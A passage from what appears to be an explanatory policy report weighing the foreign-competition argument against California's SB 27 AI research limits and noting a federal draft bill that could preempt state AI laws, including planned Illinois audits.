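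How much the worry about foreign rivals matters depends on how much a constraint slows a company down. A company that is six months ahead of a foreign rival can spend one month on an audit and still be five months ahead. If a rule halves its speed, the rival will catch up in a year. SB 27, a new California bill, would limit the computing power that companies can use for AI research and make them wait before using new models in that research, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *RTFB*. Mowshowitz supports the bill because he thinks AI that improves itself could be less than a year away, but he agrees that the bill could seriously slow progress. Unless other countries adopt similar limits, the worry about foreign rivals is a serious argument against a bill like that, though it is a weak argument against letting employees report lies.

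The state laws may not last in their present form. The federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. A bipartisan draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would create federal rules and, for three years, override state laws on developing AI models, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Nobody had formally introduced it by early December 2026. If Congress passes it before the first Illinois audits in 2028, those audits may never happen.
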